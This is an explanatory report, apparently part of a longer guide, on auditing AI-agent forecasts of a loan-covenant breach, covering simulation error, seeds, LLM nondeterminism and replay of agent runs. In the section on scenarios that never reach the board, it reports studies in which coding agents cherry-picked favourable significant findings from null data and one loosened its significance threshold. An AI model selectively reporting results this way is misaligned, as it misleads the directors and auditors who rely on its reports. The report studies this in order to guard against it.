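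Some assumptions are easy to miss. Suppose Tarnbeck's own EBITDA has a standard deviation of 7m and Osmere's has one of 3m. If the two companies' earnings rise and fall together, the combined standard deviation is 10m. If they vary independently, it is √(7² + 3²) = 7.6m, and the probability of a breach drops to just under 5%. A pump maker and a valve maker probably sell to many of the same customers, so 10m is the safer figure. But a simulation that draws each company's earnings separately treats them as independent, and directors won't notice unless the register lists that assumption.

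The bell curve is also an assumption, and it can understate how bad the worst outcomes are. Soleimani compared the average loss in the worst 5% of cases with the smallest loss in that group. The average was 1.86 times as large in the main portfolio's historical data, but only about 1.15 times as large in the main simulations, which drew from a normal distribution. Company earnings may behave differently from investment portfolios, but Tarnbeck should test a curve that makes extreme outcomes more likely before relying on the 10%.

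The 10% also covers only one test date, while a loan usually has several. Over four yearly tests, each with a 10% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 34% if the years were independent, and lower if bad years tended to come together. The FRC suggests that directors look beyond the minimum 12 months when later covenant tests could threaten the company.

### Sampling error and the seed

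A single formula is enough when only EBITDA varies. A realistic model also varies orders, energy prices and exchange rates, and may have no simple formula for the result. The program then uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for the inputs thousands of times and counting how often the covenant is breached. If that happens in 1,000 of 10,000 draws, the estimated probability of a breach is 10%.

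Another 10,000 draws would give a slightly different count. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003

The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so about 95% of repeat simulations would give a result between 9.4% and 10.6%. With a million draws, it would shrink to 0.03 points. More draws would not help with the choice between 8m and 12m, which moves the result from 5% to 14%. If the board paper said "10%, plus or minus 0.6 points", directors might think that range covered all the uncertainty, when it covers only sampling error.

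Soleimani's results show a similar gap. Sampling error was at most about 0.9% of each estimated loss, while the losses varied by 17.9% of their average from one scenario to another. The assumed fall in share prices for each percentage point of lost economic growth also had a large effect. Raising it from 2% to 5% increased the average estimated loss from 3.5 to 4.6 times the historical baseline. Soleimani tried to estimate this value from 43 quarters of US data, but the relationship had the wrong sign, so the value remained a judgement.

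A program normally generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed, inputs and program version will normally produce the same 10,000 draws and the same count. If the log includes the seed, the number of draws and the version of the random-number software, an auditor can reproduce a result of 10.2% exactly. Any difference then points to a change in the inputs or the code, because chance can't explain it.

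Fixing the seed makes a simulation's results repeatable, even if its assumptions are wrong. *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for UK government analysts, lists repeatability alongside independence, grounding in reality, objectivity, managed uncertainty and robustness. Recording the seed helps only with repeatability. The auditor should also run the program with a few other seeds. If the answer moves by several points, the program is using too few draws.

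Seeds are less dependable for the language model itself. Soleimani sent the same seed with every request to GPT-5.6-luna, but only 54% of the growth figures were identical when the run was repeated. The scenarios therefore need to be saved even when the seed is recorded.

### Explaining the forecast to directors

Sensitivity analysis, as in the table of standard deviations, changes one assumption at a time and measures the effect on the forecast. Removing the disputed add-back lowers expected EBITDA to 67m and raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 16%. Suppose instead that the add-back stays, but every 1m of missing EBITDA adds 0.5m to net debt because the group has less cash to repay its loans. The group then breaches the covenant if EBITDA falls below 58.75m, and the probability of a breach is 13%. With both changes, it is 19%. The FRC calls changing several assumptions together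 scenario analysis. It matters here because a recession would reduce both earnings and cash.

A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome and works back to what would cause it. The FRC mentions covenant breaches as one use. Tarnbeck's covenant breaks if EBITDA falls by 12.9m. Suppose the combined group has sales of 350m, and every euro of lost sales reduces EBITDA by 40 cents. Then losing about 32m of sales, or 9%, would break the covenant. Directors may well remember the last time sales fell by 9%, even if they have no view on whether the standard deviation should be 8m or 12m. The agent can suggest combinations of causes, such as a smaller fall in sales together with higher energy prices, and the scenario model can calculate whether each combination would break the covenant. Estimating how likely each combination is still requires judgement.

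Back-testing compares earlier forecasts with what happened. One year without a breach can't confirm that the probability of a breach was 10%, because that result is also likely at 5% or 14%. But a standard deviation of 10m also implies that EBITDA has an 80% chance of landing between about 57m and 83m. If the finance team forecast an 80% range every year for ten years, about eight of the results should fall inside their ranges. If the ranges were right, five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time, so that outcome would be good evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

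### Narrow and anchored forecasts

The finance team might try to get the standard deviation by asking the agent for a forecast 100 times and measuring the spread. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tried something similar with GPT-4o, now an old model. They gave it 2,368 descriptions of economic experts and asked it to answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of forecasters as each expert, using survey rounds from 2013 to 2025.

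The model's median forecasts were about as accurate as those of the human panel, but the simulated experts hardly disagreed with one another. Their forecasts of the following year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. Removing the expert descriptions did not measurably change accuracy.

Disagreement between forecasters, even human ones, isn't the same as uncertainty about the outcome. A spread this narrow would be dangerous at Tarnbeck. If the agent's repeated forecasts had a standard deviation of 2m and the finance team entered that figure in the register, the calculated probability of a breach would be practically zero.

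Forecasts can also depend heavily on numbers in the prompt. Soleimani's 30 prompt templates each suggested a range for how far growth should fall and told the model not to default to the middle. GPT-5.6-luna's averages were still within 0.2 percentage points of the midpoints. Removing the suggested ranges reduced the average shortfall in growth from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points and the standard deviation from 1.48 to 0.63. With the ranges, the ten most severe scenarios for the main portfolio all came from one template. Soleimani did not establish which set of recessions was more realistic.

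If Tarnbeck's standing instructions mention "a downturn of 10% to 20%", an agent that returns 15% may have simply taken the midpoint. The person who wrote the instructions would then be the source of the assumption, and the register should name them.

A scenario's description is also a poor guide to its numbers. Soleimani used another language model to rate how severe each description sounded, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the change in growth (about −0.12). Nobody had checked the ratings against expert opinion, so the true correlation may be stronger. Still, a director who finds the description of a recession alarming should look at the fall in EBITDA before concluding that the test was severe.

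### When the model already knows the outcome

Back-testing an agent is harder than back-testing a spreadsheet, because the language model's training data may include the outcome. For example, a model asked in 2026 to forecast pump demand for 2020 using only information from 2019 has already been trained on text about the pandemic. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably help. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports that a model asked for past values of economic and financial variables often reproduced them almost exactly. Hiding identifying details or telling the model to respect a historical cut-off did not prevent this. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites FINSABER, a project in which much of the extra investment return credited to language models disappeared once results were corrected for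 look-ahead bias and for testing only on companies that survived.

Two papers offer ways to check whether a model is recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests whether a model's forecasts have more predictive power when the model is more likely to recall the direction of the outcome. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training data covered. It also builds a currency portfolio purely from what the model recalls, as a benchmark for its forecasts.

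The cleanest test uses events that happened after the model's training data ends. Iadisernia and Camassa had six survey rounds from after that point and found no systematic loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but six rounds are too few to be conclusive.

Tarnbeck's internal accounts are unlikely to be in any model's training data, although news about its industry probably is. The company can back-test its scenario program on older years if the inputs come from forecasts saved at the time, because the program has no memory of those years. To test the agent's own choices, the company should save each forecast now and compare it with the result later, which will take a long time with one result a year.

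### Scenarios that never reach the board

Suppose the agent runs 20 scenarios and the company breaches a covenant in six of them. The board paper presents only three scenarios, none with a breach. Every figure is correct and fully traceable to its source. The directors can't tell from the paper that breaches were left out, because three scenarios chosen at random would include no breach about 32% of the time.

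Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how readily agents select favourable results. They gave four frontier agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Researchers often call a result significant if one at least that strong would occur no more than 5% of the time when no effect exists, so an analysis fixed in advance would find a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

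Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had run, but this failed because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. In a separate test on real data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. So an agent's assurance that it hasn't picked a favourable result is weak evidence.

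Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this selection by running the agent again on smaller samples of the data. They sort the samples by whether the original analysis looks at least as favourable on them as it did at first, then count how often a fresh run of the agent chooses that analysis in each group:

corrected p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the share of runs on favourable samples that choose the analysis again, and b is the same share for the other samples. If p is 0.04, a is 80% and b is 20%, the corrected value is 0.14, and the finding is no longer significant. In simulations, the method brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

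The method would be hard to use on the Tarnbeck paper because it needs a dataset large enough to divide, and a company has only one EBITDA figure a year. It also assumes that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing results, so it would not apply if a finance director kept rewording the question until the results showed the covenant holding.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science (2026)* found a smaller effect when two coding agents were told to choose, from several defensible methods, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both increases were within the statistical uncertainty. The instruction had more effect on one agent's conclusions, and in one run an agent loosened its significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. This is compatible with the first result,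 because an agent can calculate a fair range of results and still report a favourable one. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one finding each agent reported, whereas these percentages cover all the estimates an agent calculated.

Tarnbeck can reduce the opportunity by setting its rules before the run. The audit committee could approve a list of scenarios and define "the covenant holds" as leverage of no more than 3.5 in all of them. The agent could add its own scenarios, but the harness, not the model, would print a line in the board paper such as "20 scenarios run, 6 breaches, 3 shown".

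The assumptions need the same protection, since changing them can alter the result far more than changing the seed. Running the simulation with 20 different seeds and keeping the lowest result would typically lower a result of 10% to about 9.4%. Changing the standard deviation from 10m to 8m lowers the same 10% to 5%. The register should therefore give a date and a reason for each change, and the board paper should list any changes the finance team made after seeing a result.

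A scenario log contains only the scenarios that somebody ran. All 20 could concern a general fall in demand and omit the case where Osmere's largest customer leaves after the takeover. Directors who know the industry may think of that case when the agent and the finance team do not, so they should see the list while there is still time to add to it.

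## Getting the same output from the same model input

An auditor can repeat Tarnbeck's simulation exactly if the log has the seed and the program version, but the language model's part is harder to repeat. Suppose an internal auditor sends the saved prompt from the last model call in run 19 to the same model and gets a different paragraph about the covenant. The auditor can't tell whether someone altered the log or the model produced different text from the same prompt.

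A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input and configuration, so a mismatch between a rerun and the recorded output would show that the input, the configuration or the record had changed. It would also stop a finance director from resubmitting the same prompt until he got a more favourable paragraph, though he could still reword the question. Without determinism, the same input can produce different tool calls as well as different text.

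### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The conversion depends on a setting called the temperature, T:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the draft so far reads "On these assumptions the covenant", and only three words have a real chance of coming next: "holds" with a score of 2, "should" with 1 and "may" with 0.

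| Temperature | "holds" | "should" | "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, about one draft in 11 would continue with "may", which a director would read differently from "holds". The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software uses greedy decoding, which means it takes the token with the highest score.

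At higher temperatures, fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable only if the scores are the same each time. In practice the scores often differ, which may be why many of Soleimani's growth figures changed between runs despite the fixed seed.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

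All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so the 80 different texts among the completions don't necessarily give different answers. In a board paper, however, one version might have "holds" where another has "should hold", which would change the meaning.

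The cause lies in how computers add. They store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add two fees of 0.4m to Tarnbeck's net debt of 200m:

(200 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 200 + 0.4 = 200

200 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 200 + 0.8 = 201

In the first line, rounding removes each fee as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the fees together are large enough to survive. Real formats keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example with 0.1 and 10²⁰, a one followed by 20 zeros:

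(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In another of its examples, shuffling eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals.

### How other customers' requests change the result

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the computations behind a model's answer normally don't depend on which core finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the model's additions.

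The order of the additions changes because servers process requests in batches. Processing many customers' requests together is much more efficient than processing them one by one, and the batch size rises and falls with traffic. The GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the batch contains only that row, two cores add one pair each, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, so one core adds a + b + c + d from left to right, and the result can round differently.

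LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also alter the responses, especially in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

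So the number of other people using the same server at 14:02 can affect the wording of Tarnbeck's paper, even though none of their data reaches it. Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the second most likely. When the two are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

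Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests on a small Llama model one at a time, then repeated them in changing batches. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged almost completely.

### Three ways to fix the order, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller model, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

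Both vLLM and its competitor SGLang now offer modes based on this idea. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. It also slows requests that don't need a deterministic answer if they share a batch with one that does. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

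Their own system, LLM-42, checks the output after generating it:

1. The server generates a block of tokens, for example 64, by the usual fast method.
2. It recomputes the block in a pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens that match, up to the first difference, and takes the next token from the recomputation.
4. It discards everything after that point and resumes from there.

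With LLM-42, users can switch the check on for individual requests, and they then receive only checked tokens for those requests. This would suit a company that needs repeatable output for its board papers but not for everyday queries. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built, processes each incoming prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, filling empty slots with dummy requests. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But it needs heavy traffic to be efficient. With a single active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode at batch sizes above 64. A server that Tarnbeck ran for one agent would spend most of its time processing dummy requests.

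The two teams report conflicting results for LLM-42's speed. Its developers found that even when every request needed determinism, it beat SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant mode under that condition. They also found that it discarded 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, and a rounding difference may change which ones. The teams used different models, workloads and rival systems, and each tested its own invention, so the results don't show which system is faster in general.

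CoRun's determinism test was also small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. The Feynman completions first diverged at the 103rd token, so comparing only the first eight would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues did compare the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal differences before any word changes, and gave a mathematical argument for why the method works. A longer test would still have been more convincing.

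### Determinism for the whole server

Other things vary besides batch size. A server may cut a long prompt into chunks, whose size can depend on how busy the server is. It may also store intermediate results from one request and reuse them when another begins with the same text, as every prompt containing Tarnbeck's standing instructions does.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the server as a whole. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both answers reach. The way the server schedules, batches or stores the work must not change those scores.

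The test used 784 comparisons per model. Of these, 296 changed the batch, 90 changed the chunks and 14 reused stored results. The other 384 compared the scores from generating an answer with those from submitting the same text as a prompt. The table gives the total number of matches. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative kernels for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.

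| Server and mode | Matches on Llama3.1-8B | Matches on Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 of 784 | 78 of 784 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 of 784 | 209 of 784 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 of 784 | 447 of 784 |
| SGLang, default | 269 of 784 | 130 of 784 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 of 784 | 291 of 784 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 of 784 | 338 of 784 |
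| Vosti | 784 of 784 | 784 of 784 |

A supplier who tested only the Llama model could honestly call three of the four production modes deterministic, but all four would fail on Gemma. If Tarnbeck buys a product with such a mode, its IT staff should ask which model the supplier tested and which variations the test covered. The totals don't measure how often the modes fail in everyday use, because nearly half of the comparisons concern one unusual situation and a difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes a word. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug.

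The team's own server, Vosti, uses the same kernel settings whatever the load and reuses stored results only after checking that the earlier text matches exactly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The team also wrote computer-checked proofs that scheduling and storage can't change the scores. The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected.

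Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In a simulated agent workload with long prompts and several turns, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as those modes. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang, and it took longer than either program to process prompts. So far it runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so Tarnbeck could not use it for many of the largest models.

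Determinism also doesn't make an answer right. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition. Determinism doesn't make the model more certain either. If "holds" scores slightly higher than "may", a deterministic server will produce "holds" every time, and the finance team will never see that "may" scored almost as high.

### An early test on financial tasks

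*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), which predates most of these systems, measured how often five models gave the same output when repeating a financial task. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote database queries and drafted short client summaries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

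| Model | Where it ran | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local computer, with Ollama | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | IBM's cloud | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent and recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated financial work. They describe the inconsistency of very large models as a property of their architecture.

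The data can't support that conclusion. The only model with 120 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B, also differed from the others in being a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers. Later research found that rounding has larger effects in both mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models. The models may also have run on different software, even within IBM's cloud. The trend isn't steady either, since Mistral-Medium, which the paper lists at "40B+" parameters, was less consistent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

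The strongest evidence against an effect of model size comes from the Feynman experiment, which used a model with 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the kernels made its outputs identical in all 1,000 runs. The model stayed the same, so its size can't have caused the outputs to vary.

Sixteen runs are also too few for precise figures. A score of 12.5% means two runs out of 16, and the paper's 95% confidence interval for it is 3.5% to 36%. A perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. On database queries, GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent at the higher temperature than at the lower one, scoring 31.3%, probably by chance.

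Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores. Their results still show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs and that services can differ greatly. A company should therefore test the service it plans to use on its own questions. It should not choose a small model for the board paper just because it gives the same output each time, since a model can make the same mistake about the add-back 16 times out of 16.

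### When two different figures count as the same

The percentages in the table count only identical text. *LLM Output Drift* checks figures separately and allows a tolerance of 5%, which it attributes to accounting practice on materiality. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts.

In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (Federal Register, 1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying only on the common rule of thumb that misstatements below 5% are immaterial unless the circumstances are especially bad. They wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accept 5% as a first step, after which the company has to consider all the relevant circumstances. The bulletin remains current, and Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* reports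 that experts saw no reason to change it on its 25th anniversary.

The bulletin's list of circumstances includes whether a misstatement affects compliance with a loan covenant. Suppose Tarnbeck's agent reports leverage of 3.36 after a 15% fall in EBITDA in one run, and 3.51 in a second run that leaves out the add-back. The figures differ by 4.5%, so a 5% tolerance would treat them as the same, even though only the second shows a breach of the covenant.

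The bulletin's reasoning also applies to Tarnbeck's internal paper, although the bulletin itself covers only published financial statements. A better test would require figures copied from the ledger to match exactly and allow calculated figures to differ only by rounding. It would separately check whether the runs agree on whether the covenant holds.

### What a customer of a hosted model can control

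Tarnbeck buys access to a model on a vendor's servers, so it can't install batch-invariant kernels or CoRun, but it can control what it sends. The harness can fix the temperature and the seed where the vendor offers these settings, and it can save the exact prompt. It also needs to keep any retrieved documents in a consistent order, because the same clauses in a different order make a different input. Khatchadourian and Franco used a strict sorting rule to do this.

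The vendor controls the batch sizes, GPUs, kernels and number formats, and its mistakes can also change the output. Khatchadourian and Franco recount that Anthropic reported in September 2025 that an incorrectly compiled sampling program had caused random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. A customer who kept every setting the same could have received different answers and found no cause in its own records.

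The vendor can also replace the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists model changes and withdrawal of the service among the risks of depending on one vendor's remote system. Tarnbeck can avoid an unnoticed change by requesting a dated version instead of "model-a", but only while the vendor offers that version.

Once the vendor retires the March 2026 version, Tarnbeck can no longer repeat the model calls from run 19 at any temperature. Sending the old prompts to the successor only shows how the successor answers. Tarnbeck should therefore ask for advance notice of retirements in the contract. During the notice period, the finance team can send a set of saved prompts to both versions and check whether any figures or conclusions change. Internal audit can also use that time to repeat any calls already in dispute.

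A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can store the model file and choose a deterministic mode, but it must buy or rent GPUs and do without the models that vendors offer only as a service. The guarantees of CoRun and Vosti apply only to a fixed configuration, and a change of GPU or kernel version can alter the output. To reproduce run 19 near the end of a seven-year loan, Tarnbeck would need to have kept the model, the serving software and a compatible GPU in working order. Saving the model's original output takes a few kilobytes, and the company needs that copy anyway to compare with any repeated answer.

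## Replaying a whole agent run

Even a deterministic model would not repeat run 19 today, because the restated ledger would put a different figure into its prompt. An auditor repeating a run of 400 tool calls therefore has to decide what the tools should return, as well as which model to use.

### Three ways to go back over a run

The auditor can reread the record, rerun the agent with tools that return their saved results, or rerun it with live tools.

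| Method | What runs again | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the record | Nothing | What information did the agent have in May, and what did it do with it? |
| Frozen rerun | The model, with saved tool results | Would the agent reach the same conclusion again from the same information? |
| Live rerun | The model and the tools | What would the agent conclude from today's data? |

When the lenders dispute the add-back, the board mostly needs the record of the original run. Only that record can show whether the agent opened the loan agreement in May, because a rerun might open it even if the original run didn't. A frozen rerun helps the board check whether it happened to receive an unusually favourable draft.

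A live rerun is closer to a new analysis than to a check of the old one. It may also be impossible, since sellers usually close the data room after a sale, and the agent could then no longer fetch Osmere's 20m from it. If a live rerun finishes and reports leverage of 3.51 where the paper had 3.36, the restated accounts could be the cause, or the model may have treated the add-back differently. If ten frozen reruns all give 3.36, the restated accounts are the more likely cause.

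Software suppliers use the word "replay" for all three methods and for others. In September 2026, the default replay in NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, returned the model's saved answers and ran the tools live, which is the reverse of a frozen rerun. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports in *NovaFabric* that this replay worked without a live model call in all ten test scenarios, but that only two of ten workloads with tools finished, because the software could not return saved tool results. This kind of replay tests the program around the model, but it can't show whether the model would answer differently, because the model doesn't run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's second *NovaFabric* report (October 2026) describes a version that can also return many saved tool results, but contains no new test of it.

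ActiveGraph, another open-source system, returns the saved answers of both the model and the tools. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) demonstrates this on an investment review of three companies, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The demonstration runs entirely on saved responses and produces an identical log every time. Nakajima notes that this repeatability applies to the log, and that running the agent afresh is not reproducible. A vendor could show Tarnbeck's board such a demonstration and call the agent "100% reproducible", but the claim would be true only of replaying the saved run.

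### When the agent asks for something new

In a frozen rerun, the agent may make a request that it didn't make in the original run. ActiveGraph files each saved tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. If the agent requested EBITDA from the ledger for the "12 months to 30 April 2026" in run 19 but requests it for the "year to April 2026" in the rerun, the hashes differ and the software finds no saved result, although both requests mean the same thing. In the rerun, it might also request Osmere's customer list, which nobody saved because the agent didn't need it in run 19.

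Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a frozen replay needs a rule for such unmatched calls. There are several possible rules, and each affects what the rerun can show:

- Stopping at the unmatched call shows where the two runs parted, but not what the rerun would have concluded.
- Sending the call to the live ledger lets the agent finish, but mixes May's figures with November's.
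- Returning an error also lets it finish, but then the rerun partly tests how the agent copes with missing data.
- Returning the closest saved result risks answering another question, for example by supplying EBITDA with the add-back when the agent asked for it without.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that NovaFabric stops a rerun at a mismatch by default. It also reports a failure if the rerun ends with any saved result unused, so it would catch a rerun that never opened the loan agreement. In a more permissive setting, it records each mismatch and lets the rerun continue.

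Tarnbeck could avoid much of the problem by keeping a dated copy of the ledger and the documents, not just the results the agent received. The tools could then run new queries as they would have on 12 May. This takes more storage, but the company needs versioned sources anyway to trace its figures.

A replay also needs a rule for repeated calls. The ledger query in run 19 timed out once before it succeeded, so the record has two outcomes for the same request. *Chronicle*, a testing tool from Microsoft researchers Chawla and Koul (2026), returns saved results in their original order, so the second call gets the second result. They report that a replay fails if a frozen step occurs more or fewer times than in the record. This check misses steps that occur in a different order but the same number of times.

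Chronicle can also freeze some steps and run the others with new code. Suppose Tarnbeck adds a check that blocks any add-back without the lenders' written consent. To find out whether the check would have stopped the May paper, the developers could freeze everything up to the add-back and run the check live. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, a trading agent received a request for about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Their test, which ran the trading agent's tool live, failed with the old code and passed once the tool had a limit. The other five incidents showed the same pattern. A test that froze every step failed even after the repair, because it returned the old result without running the repaired tool. The incidents were small and used simulated models, so they show that the method works in principle but don't measure how many faults it would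 catch in a real agent.

### What counts as the same run

After a rerun, the auditor has to compare it with the original. Two runs can reach the same conclusions and differ in almost everything else, so Khatchadourian distinguishes several levels of comparison.

| Level | What has to match | Example of a difference at Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final answer | One paper reports that the covenant holds, the other that it breaks |
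| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called, in any order | Only one run opened the loan agreement |
| Order | The sequence of tool names | One run opened the agreement only after calculating leverage |
| Arguments | The inputs to each call | One run asked for EBITDA with the add-back, the other without |
| Results | What each call returned | The same query returned 50m in May and a restated figure in November |

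A log that keeps only tool names can support the first three levels. In such a log, a query for EBITDA with the add-back looks the same as a query without it.

Long runs also need to be aligned before they are compared. If a rerun makes one extra ledger query near the start, a comparison by position would mark nearly every later call as changed. NovaFabric first pairs tool calls that have the same name and arguments, then pairs the remaining calls to each tool in order. The extra query then appears as a single added call.

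*Replayable Financial Agents* counts agreement by unanimity: the share of cases in which every repeat gives the same result. This number depends heavily on how many times the agent runs. Suppose an agent concludes "covenant holds" 90% of the time and "covenant breaks" 10% of the time, and that its runs are independent. The probability that all of them agree is:

3 runs: 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

8 runs: 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ = 0.43

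The same agent's runs all agree 73% of the time when it is run three times, and 43% of the time when it is run eight times. A supplier that ran each question three times would therefore appear to have a much more consistent product than a competitor that ran each question eight times.

*DFAH-Bench* uses the share of runs that give the most common result. For the same agent, this share averages about 91% over three runs and 90% over eight, so it depends much less on the number of repeats. However, it can never fall to zero, because even when three runs all give different results, each result accounts for 33% of the runs.

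### The same decision by different routes

In one test in *Replayable Financial Agents*, an agent looked much more consistent when measured by its decisions than by the order in which it used its tools. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, handled 50 invented errors in financial data three times each. For each error, it chose between an automatic fix, escalation to a person and quarantine. It made the same decision all three times for 84% of the errors, but used its tools in the same order all three times for only 26%.

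In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian reports 94.7% and 67.3% for the same model and task, measured as the share of runs with the most common result. Together, the two sets of percentages imply that the agent called the same tools in the same order in all three runs for 13 cases and in two of the three runs for 25. In the other 12 cases, each run had a different sequence of tool calls.

The high agreement on decisions is also less impressive than it looks. In 49 of the 50 cases, the agent's most common decision was "quarantine", although the labels that came with the cases were spread much more evenly. An agent that gives nearly every case the same answer will show high agreement between runs, whatever it looks up. The software that read the agent's answers could also insert a default decision when it failed to find one, without recording that it had done so, so some of the agreement may have come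 from these defaults rather than the agent.

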